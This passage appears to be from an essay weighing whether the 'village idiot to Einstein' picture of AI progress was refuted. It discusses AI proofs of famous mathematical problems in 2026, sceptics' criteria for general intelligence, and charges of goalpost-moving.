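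He kept his condition, and outsiders can observe whether it is met. However, he added that even meeting it "wouldn't be mindblowing", because some interesting concepts might also turn out to be easy to find. He is entitled to be uncertain, but critics have little to test if he partly withdraws the condition before anything has met it. His example of hard programming also soon became outdated, when GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for a new minimum spanning tree algorithm that November.

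Experts disagree about how new the models' ideas are. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the AI results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. By djbinder's count, counterexamples have since become a small minority of the AI results on famous problems. The category of new applications is so broad that it would include much excellent human mathematics.

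Jared Lichtman, an expert on one of the problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved, thought its proof might be the first by an AI to come from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. Mo Putera records this on a page of short notes on LessWrong, along with the objection that mathematicians also invent definitions and formal systems. A proof can be beautiful without introducing either. Mathematicians often need years to find out whether a new concept is useful, so it is too early to expect a clear answer about the ideas of autumn 2026.

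### Explaining the results of autumn 2026

In response to the wave of results, Wyeth wrote that famous theorems used to have little commercial value but now help AI companies with marketing and recruitment, so much more money goes into finding them. Many more theorems might then be proved even if no model were better at mathematics than the best people. He wished he had published this worry before the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster feared in that dispute that OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions in which he and Levent Alpöge had used OpenAI's software to work on the problem. OpenAI denied the allegations.

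Extra money can explain only a little of the change. Wyeth cites an estimate, from Claude Fable 5.1, that spending on mathematical research had risen by 40% to 50%. If 50% more money produced 50% more results, the old record of four famous problems solved in a year would have risen to six. djbinder counts 32 solved in six months, about ten times that rate. The companies aimed their money at famous problems, which would raise the expected number, but hardly tenfold.

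Wyeth used this to warn that a count of theorems is a poor measure of a model's ability. That is still true when the count is very high. He wasn't trying to bring back his old conclusion, which he had given up at the start of the year.

Working mathematicians also had reasons for caution. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) wrote on 27 October that AI had gone from a mildly useful toy to something close to indispensable within months. But dynomight estimated that it raised productivity by only about 50%, because research also involves thinking of theorems, reorganising the argument and understanding it, and AI was still bad at parts of that. dynomight concluded that humans were not yet obsolete for math.

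The predictions by Ruthenis and Byrnes in the table all predate this wave, so they don't show whether either would keep the same condition now. However, Byrnes continued to argue in 2026 that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, which is consistent with his earlier view.

### Conditions that no behaviour could meet

In a September 2025 reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis reported being "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". Ruthenis had spent months using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, and both had shown less understanding than expected.

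In the reply, Ruthenis compared a language model to an enormous flowchart that lists a suitable action for every possible situation. A large enough flowchart would act exactly like a general intelligence, but Ruthenis denied that it would be one. Ruthenis took the same view of Cyc, the project to type common sense into a computer, which by then contained 30 million statements and had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform the world or wipe out humanity anyway, but wrote that even a model that wiped out humanity "will still not be an AGI".

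This could be right as a theory of how language models work. But it can't serve as a starting condition for the chart, because critics could never point to anything a model had done to show that the condition had been met.

Ruthenis had also offered observable conditions, pointing to a list when a reader of *A Bear Case* asked what would change the author's mind. One critic summarised the list as finishing a Pokémon game at the first attempt, solving programming, or making people unnecessary for decisions, and complained that a system that could do these things would practically be a general intelligence already. Another participant defended the list by arguing that researchers had wrongly thought chess and convincing conversation required general intelligence, so the remaining tests have to be close to general intelligence itself. The participant accepted the drawback that people may not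 see general AI coming until the last moment.

Byrnes's criterion, building a billion-dollar company, is observable, and he named it early enough. But the village idiot couldn't build such a company, and Einstein probably couldn't either, so the criterion is far too demanding to mark the bottom of the human range. It illustrates what people can achieve together and without supervision.

Learning on the job is a better candidate, because even the least able adult does it. Vladimir Nesov, who also replied to Mowshowitz, wrote that its absence made the models of 2025 "clearly non-AGI", and that people had widely come to see this as an important obstacle only that year. So defenders took up this condition two years after GPT-4, when critics already thought AI had passed the village idiot. The idea is older, since Yudkowsky described intelligence in 2008 as an ability to learn.

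### The critics' charge and the reply

The critics' case doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest. Each sceptic might keep to a single condition, but when models meet it, another sceptic has a harder one, so the group never has to give up the chart. One participant in the 2025 discussion wrote that "the goalpost-moving is giving me vertigo" after listing how much models had improved in a year.

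People also used the claim to argue that there would be almost no time between harmless and dangerous AI. Instead, they have had years to use systems of roughly human ability, study them and watch them fail. This is why another participant thought that if AI still couldn't replace even poor professionals, the claim "might technically not be falsified", but its spirit might be. People have had those years even if defenders are right about how to define general capability.

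The best reply is that the condition was part of the argument from the start. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of intelligence was already about general ability, and Bostrom's 2014 forecast began from a machine with general smartness. On this view, critics refuted a version of the claim that left out the word "general".

The reply works for an ordinary person's general ability to learn and to cope with the unfamiliar. It doesn't cover original insight, new mathematical concepts or algorithms like the brain's, but the early texts don't require any of these at the village idiot's mark. Wyeth joked that language models were approaching the average human because they were "capable of only limited original thought". If the average human has little original thought, that is a good reason not to make it the entry requirement for the human range.

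The reply also doesn't defend everything that people around Yudkowsky expected. The former employee of his institute remembered a forecast that AI would be almost useless for intellectual work until shortly before it could overpower humanity. This forecast assumes that AI does little impressive work until it is general, and that it advances very fast once it is. A defender has to give up one of these assumptions, depending on whether they count today's language models as general. If the models are general, they have been advancing for years, not weeks. If they aren't, then AI without general ability has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it was wrong to assume that such AI would be nearly useless.

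Dropping the assumption about useless AI is reasonable and doesn't invalidate the chart. But it means admitting that the original picture contained an error, as Yudkowsky did in 2023 when he said he had thought too little about AIs with only some human abilities.

### Whether the critics named their mark in advance

Critics who call the claim refuted also rely on the condition that a chatbot's level of skill counts as the village idiot's. They should have to show that somebody set this condition before the slow progress began.

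Few of them did in the exchanges of 2025. The X user who called the chart "completely wrong" described this as a lesson of the last few years, so it was a judgement in hindsight. Buck Shlegeris said the error had been getting clearer for eight years, or since 2017, before GPT-2. His complaint must therefore have begun with something other than chatbots, and he withdrew much of it within the same discussion.

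Another critic accepted Yudkowsky's argument as late as 2022 but later decided that it had always been wrong, because people's performance varies enormously even though their brains are alike. That reason doesn't depend on language models, and AI Impacts had published the same kind of evidence for chess and Go in 2020. Critics who measure skill at separate tasks therefore stated their standard before ChatGPT, and they have kept to it. Their case is weakened, however, because the early texts weren't about separate tasks.

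The person who placed GPT-4 above the village idiot in 2023 has a better claim to have identified that level before the disputed evidence came in. GPT-4 already existed, but the dispute was about how long the next step would take, which nobody knew yet. Yudkowsky himself had used fluent language as a sign of the village idiot's level in his 2008 scenario.

In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, one sceptic of language models recalled looking at GPT-3.5 in 2022 and being unable to imagine any further progress that didn't lead straight to superintelligence. By 2025 this person thought that GPT-3.5 already had most of the general reasoning ability that language models could offer, and that later models only solved harder puzzles. They had placed a chatbot at the edge of the fast ascent, then changed their view of the chatbot when the ascent didn't follow. They may have been right to do so, but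 this is also what critics mean by moving the goalposts.

Critics also have to be consistent about the top of the range. If GPT-4 reached the village idiot's level because it could do so many separate things, then comparable evidence should count for Einstein's level, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about the strongest such evidence possible. The crossing would then have taken three years and eight months. That is far too long for anyone who expected a month, but the delay is no longer open-ended. A critic who accepts fluent conversation at the bottom but demands fully independent research at the top makes the crossing look longer than it was, and a defender who applies the strict standard only at the bottom makes it look shorter.
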